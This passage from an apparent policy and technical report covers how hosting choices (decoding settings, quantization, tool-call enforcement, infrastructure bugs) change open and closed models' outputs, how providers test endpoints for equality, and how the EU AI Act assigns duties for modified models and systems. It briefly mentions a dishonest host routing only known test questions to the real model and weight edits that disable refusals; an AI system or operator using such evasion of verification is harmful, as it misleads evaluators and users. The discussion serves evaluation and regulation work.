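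Another 318 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service uses a component called the Enforcer to restrict decoding to tokens that fit the available tools. The service also corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them. People who download the weights get neither layer, so the "official" Kimi K2 is itself a particular configuration of weights and surrounding software.

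A host's sampling defaults can also lower a model's scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of complaints about poor benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings. The company's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. A host's length limit can make a task impossible. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that some hosts cut answers off below the limit they advertised. It also reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of the science test GPQA-Diamond, and that several hosts didn't allow that many.

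### How much hosts differ

Moonshot began testing other companies' versions of its models after complaints about tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures two things. One is the share of tool calls with a valid format. The other is how well the host agrees with Moonshot's service on when to call a tool at all. With precision $P$, the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and recall $R$, the share of official calls that the host also made, the score is

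$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because decoding is random, even the official service agrees with itself imperfectly. Its repeated runs on the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 averaged 84%, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. These are some of its results from November 15, 2025:

| Host or software | Tool calls | Valid format | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | 84% (with itself) |
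| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | above 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | above 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | above 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The two measures detect different faults. Groq's calls were all valid, but it often called tools at different times from the official service. The host Together and three others called tools at the right times but got the format wrong in more than a quarter of calls. Since plain vLLM and a similar open-source program had nearly the same failure rate, these hosts were probably missing something like the Enforcer, and their copies of the weights may have been fine. A host's results for one model also don't reliably predict its results for others. DeepInfra scored 100% on format here and 86.9% with Kimi K2 Thinking on the same day. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, though it publishes the test script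 and half the test requests.

Independent testers have found gaps just as large. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) relays figures from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per host on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure's older version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Days later, after the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%.

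Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond at different hosts, four times each. From Epoch AI's chart, The Decoder estimated that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at the best of 15 hosts and below 40% at the worst. Overloaded servers explain some of that gap, because Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after retries as a wrong answer. Epoch AI also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. This is a problem for safety testing, because testers are under the most pressure to produce results just after a release.

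*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of precision from 2026. It tested 19 endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) for gpt-oss-120b, and the six that used 8-bit numbers scored on average 9.0 points lower on AIME than the thirteen that used 16-bit numbers. These figures need some caution because the paper gives the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. Its AIME scores for this model also all lie between 41.5% and 51.0%, about half of what Artificial Analysis measured at most hosts. The two teams evidently ran the model differently, and this affected the scores more than the choice of host did.

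### Testing whether two endpoints give the same outputs

Benchmark scores can miss a change that affects other kinds of request. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore proposed comparing the outputs themselves. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the host and from a trusted copy of the weights, with the same decoding settings. For any two answers to one prompt, a program counts the positions at which they contain the same token or character. Let $s$ be the average of this count. Apart from scaling, the test statistic is

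$$D=s(\text{ref},\text{ref})+s(\text{host},\text{host})-2\,s(\text{ref},\text{host})$$

If both sources have the same output distribution, a host answer resembles a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and $D$ differs from zero only by chance. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 20 positions, two host answers at 24, and a host answer and a reference answer at 18. Then $D = 20 + 24 - 2 \times 18 = 8$.

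To judge whether 8 is too large to be chance, the tester draws *both* samples from the reference, calculates $D$, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 1% of these values reach 8, the test rejects equality at the 1% level. In trials with deliberately altered models, using a looser 5% level and ten answers per prompt, the method's median detection rate was 77.4%.

In summer 2024, the team applied it to 31 endpoints at nine hosts, covering four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon, two of four at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All of Together's endpoints passed, although it had disclosed that it used quantization and was one of only two hosts to disclose changes of this kind. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded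 Together. The hosts have changed their software many times since, so the method remains more useful than the ranking.

A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not whether they are worse or why they differ. On a coding benchmark, the statistical distance between endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues compared five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a trusted copy. Two of the hosts that diverged most, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an earlier chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

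Passing the test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to resellers of models such as GPT-5, points out that the test covers only the prompts sampled. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, a tactic Wu and colleagues list as a threat.

### When the developer is the host

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so nobody could blame an outside host's shortcuts when users complained of worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 and, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour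 of August 31. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a fault in token selection, and it developed in stages:

1. Claude calculates the next token's probabilities as 16-bit numbers. It then samples only from the likeliest tokens, taking as many as it needs to reach a combined probability such as 0.99. Finding them requires a ranking across many chips.
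2. On Google's TPU chips, the compiler ran some of these operations in 32 bits to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the likeliest token were now comparing differently rounded numbers. To illustrate with invented figures, one operation might put the highest probability at 0.4013 while another had the same token at 0.4004. A filter that kept only tokens reaching the maximum would then drop the best one.
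3. In December 2024, engineers noticed the top token disappearing at temperature zero and added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch, and took out the workaround because it seemed unnecessary.
5. The workaround had been hiding another bug. For speed, the code used an approximate search for the likeliest tokens, which should make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), it returned completely wrong results, and the best token could go missing again.

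The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 traffic. The company rolled the change back and switched to an exact search.

None of this involved new weights. The second and third bugs didn't affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, so for some days Claude's quality depended on where customers bought it. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

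### Modified model, new system or neither

If "model" means the weights, a host that changes the temperature, the template or the parser hasn't modified it. Quantized weights are harder to classify. A rule about altered weights would cover them, since every stored number may differ from the original, but a rule about additional training would not, since nobody has trained the model further. Neither rule would cover a quantized KV cache, which can also change refusals. A rule based on behavior would presumably cover CompactifAI's compressed model but not a careful 8-bit copy, though someone would have to set the threshold. The EU AI Act has its own test for when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

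It is also a stretch to say that the host has built a system. The host adds real components, but it mostly sells a service for app builders to use in their own products, with no purpose or user interface of its own. A host that changes only decoding or templates seems to have built neither a model nor a system. But it can still halve the number of tool calls, and the developer and the app builder may not know. In the Kimi case, Moonshot chose to check hosts voluntarily. Its newer test suite takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight processors each.

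A test result from one endpoint applies to another if both have the same output distribution on the relevant requests, since a score depends only on the outputs. A shared model name is poor evidence that they do. Wu and colleagues define what they test by its model family, version, precision, decoding and serving settings, and interface behavior, including the tool-call format. Li and colleagues add the time of measurement, and the Claude bugs suggest they are right to. A certificate for a host would need to specify at least these details.

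Long agent tasks make the problem worse, because a fault in a few requests can still affect many tasks. If 0.8% of calls went wrong independently, a task with 100 calls would include at least one bad call with probability $1-0.992^{100}\approx 55\%$. Anthropic's routing error was less evenly spread because follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so it affected fewer users, but more severely. Across seven routes to DeepSeek models, Wu and colleagues found little detectable connection between deviations from the reference and scores on GPQA-Diamond, where each question stands alone. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of longer command-line tasks, large occasional deviations were associated with a pass rate that fell as tasks involved more exposure to the host. Seven routes are too few to establish the cause, but a host that passes a short question-and-answer test may still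 be a poor choice for running an agent.

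## The EU AI Act: duties for models, duties for systems and the one-third rule

The EU AI Act regulates a model separately from the product around it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. It sets different duties for models and systems, and different tests for when someone who changes one takes over those duties. A scaffold barely matters in the test for models but can decide the result of the test for systems.

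### The missing definition of "AI model"

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is an AI model that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. The Act does not define "AI model" itself, even in the text as amended in July 2026, which is available in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

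According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, models are usually components of systems, and a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A scaffold or a document store would seem to be a further component, but the recital mentions neither.

The European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, set out its reading in July 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines don't list a model's parts. Some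 passages still indicate which inference layers the Commission takes into account:

- Decoding: the rule of thumb requires a model that can generate something. Weights alone produce only scores, so the "model" presumably includes some way of decoding them.
- Tools and context: a developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises such developers to describe the tool use and context length they expect, because these may bear on the model's capabilities.
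- Filters: a developer can't avoid the stricter rules for the most advanced models by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view the model still poses the risk, and the safeguards count only toward the duty to reduce it.

The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of developing that same model, before or after release. If Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came from the same pre-training run, they would be one model on this reading, despite their separate names and filters. A developer that retrains its model therefore still has the same model, but it must keep the documentation up to date and, for the most advanced models, keep assessing the risks.

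### Who has which duties

The Act has a stricter category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely. It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, not counting the computation used to run the model.

| Object | Main duties of its provider | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
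| General-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | August 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | All of the above, plus model evaluations, work to assess and reduce systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2, 2025 |
| AI system that talks to people or generates content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking generated content | August 2, 2026 |
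| High-risk AI system | Risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, a conformity assessment | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for systems in regulated products |

Suppose an app builder buys access to a developer's model, adds a system prompt, a search tool and a loop, and sells the resulting assistant to a bank under its own name. The developer keeps the duties for the model. The app builder becomes the provider of an AI system, and the bank is a deployer, the Act's term for an organization that uses a system under its own authority. If the bank had commissioned the assistant and ran it under the bank's name, the bank would be the provider instead.

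The app builder has fairly light duties for an assistant that answers questions about loan withdrawals. The builder must make sure customers know they are talking to AI, mark the generated text so that software can detect it, and avoid prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation. The Act does not generally require the builder to test how the model behaves in the new scaffold. This changes if the system becomes high-risk, for instance because the bank also uses it to assess whether people are creditworthy.

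The app builder depends on the developer for information about the model, and Article 53 requires the developer to provide it. But developers who release a model under a free and open-source license, and publish its weights and basic information about it, don't have to supply this documentation unless the model has systemic risk.

A company can also acquire a model provider's duties without changing the model's weights. According to the guidelines, this happens when a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out any use of its model on the EU market, but an app builder puts the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The Commission then considers the app builder the model's provider. The app builder would have to document how the model was trained, probably without the developer's help.

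### The one-third rule

Recital 97 recognizes that people may modify models into new ones. The Act doesn't specify when the person who does so, the downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the result. The guidelines fill the gap with a standard and an indicator. Under the standard, the modifier takes over as provider only when the change makes a significant difference to how general or capable the model is, or to its systemic risk. The indicator for such a change is the training compute used for the modification:

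$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

For a model trained with $6\times10^{25}$ operations, the one-third limit is $2\times10^{25}$. If the modifier can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace that figure with the threshold for the model's category, which is $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and $10^{23}$ for the rest.

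| Original model | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if the modifier can't know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $6\times10^{25}$ operations, systemic risk | $2\times10^{25}$ | about $3.3\times10^{24}$ |
| $3\times10^{24}$ operations, no systemic risk | $1\times10^{24}$ | about $3.3\times10^{22}$ |

The threshold is therefore lower when the original model's training compute is unknown, by a factor of six in the first example and thirty in the second. A company that retrained the larger model with $10^{25}$ operations would stay below the threshold if the developer had published the model's training compute, but would exceed it if the developer had not disclosed the figure and it could not be estimated.

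The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights $N$ times the number of training examples $D$. If the modifier trains the whole model further, $N$ stays the same and cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}\approx\frac{N\,D_{\text{modification}}}{N\,D_{\text{original}}}=\frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

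One third of the compute therefore means roughly one third as much data as the developer originally used. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The guidelines state that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold has a limited version of the basic duties. It must document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

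Many app builders fine-tune a hosted model through the developer's API and never hold the weights, so it isn't always obvious whether the builder or the developer is the modifier. According to the guidelines, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

### Whether a scaffold can modify a model

Scaffolds, new system prompts, different temperatures and larger inference budgets use no training compute, so they never meet the indicator, however much they change the results. The computation used to run a model counts only for models with systemic risk, when a developer uses a model to generate private training data. The developer must then include the computation for all the samples, even the discarded ones. The same computation does not count if the company spends it on fifty attempts at each customer's question.

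A scaffold could arguably still meet the standard behind the indicator. The guidelines treat fine-tuning as only one way of modifying a model, and the standard concerns the effect of a change, whatever the method. The effect can be large, as when repeated attempts more than tripled the share of software faults that a DeepSeek model fixed. The Commission also considers expected tool use relevant to a model's capabilities, which might suggest that adding tools changes those capabilities.

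But the arguments against seem better. The guidelines treat modifying a model and integrating it into a system as separate acts, since a company may modify a model with or without integrating it. Under the guidelines, a company that only integrates a model has the duties for systems, except in the special case of a model excluded from the EU market. The duties for modifiers would also make little sense for a scaffold, because it adds no training data to summarize. And if the developer's assessment has to allow for expected tools, it already covers the capabilities an app builder uses by connecting those tools.

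The European Commission's *General FAQ* goes further than the guidelines. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. On that wording, the threshold is the only test rather than an indicator, and adding a scaffold could never make someone a provider.

Some doubt remains about unusual scaffolds. The Commission gives systemic-risk duties to modifiers because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a large modification changes the risk. The same could be true of a scaffold that gets a model to do something its developer has never seen it do. The guidelines always require a case-by-case assessment, which leaves some room to argue that an app builder who makes such a scaffold should have these duties too, though that argument would probably fail.

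If a scaffold doesn't modify the model, the model's developer remains responsible for systemic risk. Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model as well as from its development, and the EU's Code of Practice has developers consider agentic use when they manage these risks. A developer can test typical scaffolds in advance, but it may never learn of the one that causes a problem, and the app builder who wrote that scaffold has no systemic-risk duties.

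Outside hosts that quantize or compress a model do change its weights. But rounding weights normally takes no training, so these hosts don't meet the indicator either. A careful 8-bit copy presumably wouldn't meet the standard either. But CompactifAI's compressed gpt-oss-120b, which scored far below other hosts' versions on a mathematics competition, has arguably undergone a significant change in capabilities, and the standard isn't limited to improvements. One of the Commission's reasons for the rule is that companies building on the model may need to know about the change, and that reason applies fairly strongly here. Compression is probably the clearest case in which the standard and the indicator lead to different results.

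### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems have a test of their own. Before selling such a system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if two conditions hold:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
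2. The change affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition of substantial modification covers changes to the system, so a change can qualify even if the weights stay the same. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 25, a third party that makes such a change replaces the original provider as the provider of that system.

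In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that official guidance sort changes by the layer where they occur. The categories would include fine-tuning, added tools, agent scaffolds, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, and reconfigured filters. This is a suggestion to the Commission, not law, and the paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. The proposal fits the definition, and the experiments with scaffolds suggest it is sensible. In Gringras's tests, stricter review instructions alone lowered every model's score on social bias. A comparable edit to a tool that screens job applicants could plausibly affect compliance.

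One of Schnurr's examples shows why the first condition matters. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks job applicants. Using the vendor's settings menu, its HR staff change the weight of each criterion and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This doesn't change any code or training data, but it may change the risks. If the vendor's conformity assessment covered that range of settings, this is ordinary use. If it didn't, the retailer may have become the provider of a high-risk system.

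Vendors can therefore make a broad initial assessment that covers many later changes, or a narrow one that leaves more of the reassessment to whoever makes those changes. Schnurr also sees a risk that many small updates, each harmless enough to fall outside the rule, add up to a substantially different system. A periodic review of the accumulated changes could detect this, with some extra burden on providers.

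The substantial modification test can miss dangers caused by changes outside a system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The first system's vendor recalibrates it, as planned in its assessment, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous, although neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

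A system can become high-risk without any technical change. Article 25(1)(c) applies when a third party modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it falls into a high-risk category. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template that asks for a ranked shortlist. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the strictest duties in the Act, even though its prompt does not count towards the one-third threshold.

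The original provider then has to help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments to Article 25, this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't seem to oblige a third party to tell the original provider about a modification, so the provider may not know that anyone needs its help.

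Article 25(4) also requires anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs. This duty presumably covers a company that hosts the model, whose role is otherwise hard to place in the Act. Free, open-source tools, including most popular scaffold toolkits, are exempt, but free, open-source general-purpose models are not.

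### Enforcement and guidance in 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can request information, evaluate models, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. In November 2026, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

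Which authority supervises a system depends on who built it. The AI Office monitors systems based on general-purpose models when one company provides both the model and the system, and the 2026 amendments expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities supervise most other systems. Two agents with the same weights could therefore be supervised by different authorities if the model's developer wrote one scaffold and an app builder wrote the other.

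The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Its main effect here is to delay the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives their new start date as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems inside regulated products. The one-third rule already matters for enforcement, but companies have more than a year before the duties that follow from a substantial modification apply.

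Guidance on the high-risk rules is also arriving in stages. In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. On that reading, an app builder could not avoid the high-risk category just by splitting a hiring decision among several agents. Schnurr wrote in June 2026 that guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain were still to come.

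### Whether the Act fits agents

There is little doubt that the Act covers agents, but people disagree about how well its duties fit them. ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reported in May that the Commission had updated its official answers to confirm that agents fall under the Act. ("Brokers" is a mistranslation of "agents", and RIA is the Spanish abbreviation for the Act.)

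The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents need no category of their own because the existing definitions cover them. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and has some kind of interface, which makes it an AI system. Autonomy and tool use can also be decisive when the Commission decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The Commission calls these views "only preliminary", and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

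Schnurr's objection concerns Article 25(1)(c), the rule on changes of purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Suppose a company gives a general office assistant access to its email and files, and a manager asks it to help fill a vacancy. The assistant finds forty applications, ranks them and invites the top five to interviews. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the provider sold a general assistant, and the manager never decided to deploy a hiring system. The purpose came from the steps the assistant chose, and Schnurr considers the article poorly suited to such cases.

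If the manager's request counts as changing the system's purpose, one sentence typed by an employee would make the company the provider of a high-risk system, and the company would have to carry out a conformity assessment. Schnurr warns that such a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. Under a high threshold, nobody would have to meet the high-risk requirements for a system that is choosing whom to interview. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare the agent with, because a general-purpose assistant never needed one.

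The Commission is right that its definitions are broad enough, since a model in a scaffold with tools easily meets the definition of an AI system. This doesn't answer Schnurr, who accepts that the Act applies but asks which company has the duties. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems may help establish that the assistant's linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but the company responsible could still be the developer, the app builder or the employer. The practical stakes are limited for now, because even a purpose-built hiring agent doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

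## Three proposals: define the model by its parts, its modifications or its behavior

The AI Act does not define "AI model", and the one-third rule measures only the training compute behind a change. Researchers have proposed three other ways to tell whether a change affects the model. Sun and colleagues define a model by its parts. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg sort modifications by type and by risk. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much the model's behavior has changed. None of these proposals is law, though Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the European Commission's research service.

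### How "model" came to have two meanings

Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and also reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organizations. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". Many of the official definitions derive from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, which had borrowed from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

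In 2019 the OECD described a model as an "actionable representation" of a system's surroundings, separate from the "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs. In a self-driving car, the model would predict where a cyclist is heading, and the operational logic would decide to brake.

In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and replaced "operational logic" with "AI model", but the accompanying text still defined a model as a representation. By 2024 the OECD was also describing a model as the core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. This newer meaning suits large language models, which produce the output themselves and don't obviously represent anything. But a system also turns inputs into outputs, so the newer meaning makes models and systems harder to tell apart.

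The OECD acknowledged that people interpret "model" differently and deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system. That was reasonable for a non-binding document. The EU then aligned its definition of "AI system" with the OECD's and attached separate legal duties to models and systems.

### Trained parameters and their architecture

For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues define an AI model as trained parameters and their architecture. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

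The definition by parts starts from three criteria in the OECD's 2024 text. A part belongs to the model if it is central to inference, changes during training and usually stays fixed after deployment. The definition reduces these to two: the part must be a component of the system and must consist of trained parameters. It then adds the architecture, because a list of numbers can't compute anything without an exact specification of the operations to perform.

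| Element | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapter (a common type of fine-tuning adapter) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | No, an input | No | No |
| Retrieval | The document store can be | No | No |
| Temperature | No, a setting | No | No |
| Filter without trained parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Trained filter | Yes | Yes | In some cases |

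Under a further rule, several trained parts form one model if they work together to produce a single inference and can't produce it separately. A LoRA adapter is useless without the weights it adjusts, so the two form one model. The sub-networks in a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its specialized sub-networks, also form one model.

Some inference layers are harder to classify, such as a trained verifier that scores fifty answers and picks the best. The verifier is a second network with trained parameters, so it belongs to some model, but perhaps not to the one that wrote the answers. If "a single inference" means writing one answer, the first network can do that alone, and the system contains two models. If it means delivering the best of fifty answers, the task requires both networks, and they are one model. The first reading seems better, because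 the verifier could score another model's answers just as well. On either reading, replacing the verifier with a majority vote removes trained parameters from the system, even if both methods pick the same answers.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that engineers add to a model's activations (its intermediate results) to push its behavior in some direction. Activations aren't part of the model under the definition because they disappear after each computation, but the vector persists. If engineers find the vector by training, it resembles an adapter and counts as part of the model. They can also get one without training, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another, and such a vector seems to fall outside the definition.

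This distinction is hard to defend. Suppose one layer computes $Wx+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are trained parameters and $x$ is the layer's input. Adding a steering vector $v$ gives

$$(Wx+b)+v=Wx+(b+v)$$

An engineer can therefore store $b+v$ in place of $b$ and delete the extra step. The outputs stay the same, apart from rounding, but the model's own parameters have changed. Counting the vector as part of the model in both versions would be more consistent. The definition allows this, because adding a vector is one more operation in the architecture.

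Sun and colleagues are not quite consistent about trained output filters. They classify such a filter as part of a model in some cases, but treat output filters as system components when they discuss EU law. The rule about several trained parts can reconcile these positions. A separate filter, such as the one Anthropic retrained for biology questions, can screen text from any source, so it is a small model of its own inside the system. Retraining it changes the system but not the language model. A filter that shares the language model's internal layers and can't run without them would be harder to classify.

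### Sorting modifications by risk

In a December 2025 article, Hacker and Holweg ask when a company that customizes a general-purpose model should take on a model provider's duties. They reject testing every fine-tuned model in full because it would overburden small companies. They also reject relying on a compute threshold alone because it would miss dangerous changes. Even a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways, and prompts and retrieval use no training compute.

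Their own test has two steps. The first applies the one-third rule. If the change stays below that limit or involves no training, the company carries out a "consequence scan". The scan borrows from a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice. The company becomes a provider if the change reaches the one-third limit or the scan finds a major new risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary.

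They also say how the test would usually come out:

| Change | Usual result | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Insubstantial | A potential catastrophe, for instance when the documents concern biochemical attacks |
| System prompt | Insubstantial | Instructions to produce hate speech or deceive people |
| Custom GPT (a chatbot with preset instructions and documents) | Insubstantial | Impersonating a doctor or lawyer without safeguards |
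| Light fine-tuning | Insubstantial | Biased or extremist training data |
| Training on human or AI feedback | Substantial | Tests showing that the risks haven't changed |

Changing the weights to disable refusals typically counts as a substantial modification, even if it takes little compute. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, generally produces a new model subject to the full set of duties.

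In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a factory's maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated manual, and a worker gets hurt. Although the harm is serious, they would not treat whoever built the assistant as a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents. A test that compared the assistant's answers with those documents wouldn't reveal the fault. They leave such cases to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems.

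The legal basis for this is contestable. Article 25's rule on substantial modification covers only high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to models by analogy. They rely on Recital 109, under which the duties that follow from a modification should be limited to that modification, and they accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. On their reading, a significant change in any relevant risk triggers the basic duties for models, and a change in systemic risk also triggers the stricter ones. The company making the change would also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules.

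### Measuring the change in behavior

Pacchiardi and colleagues offer two ways to compare an original model with an altered one. Their preferred method compares capability profiles. It relies on a procedure that Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, suggest for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. Testers use questions labeled by how much they demand of each ability, and estimate the model's level in four areas:

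- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The distance between the original profile $C_o$ and the altered profile $C_a$ is the sum of the changes, ignoring their direction:

$$d(C_o,C_a)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}|C_{o,i}-C_{a,i}|$$

Suppose fine-tuning moves a model from levels of 3.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 to 3.0, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.0. The distance is $0+0+0.5+1.5=2.0$. If a regulator had set the threshold at 1.5, this would be a new model. The proposal uses a sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. Four updates that each raise reasoning by 0.5 give a total distance of 2.0 from the original. The measure could therefore detect the build-up of small updates that worries Schnurr, but only if testers compare each version with the original and not with the previous version.

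The other method compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

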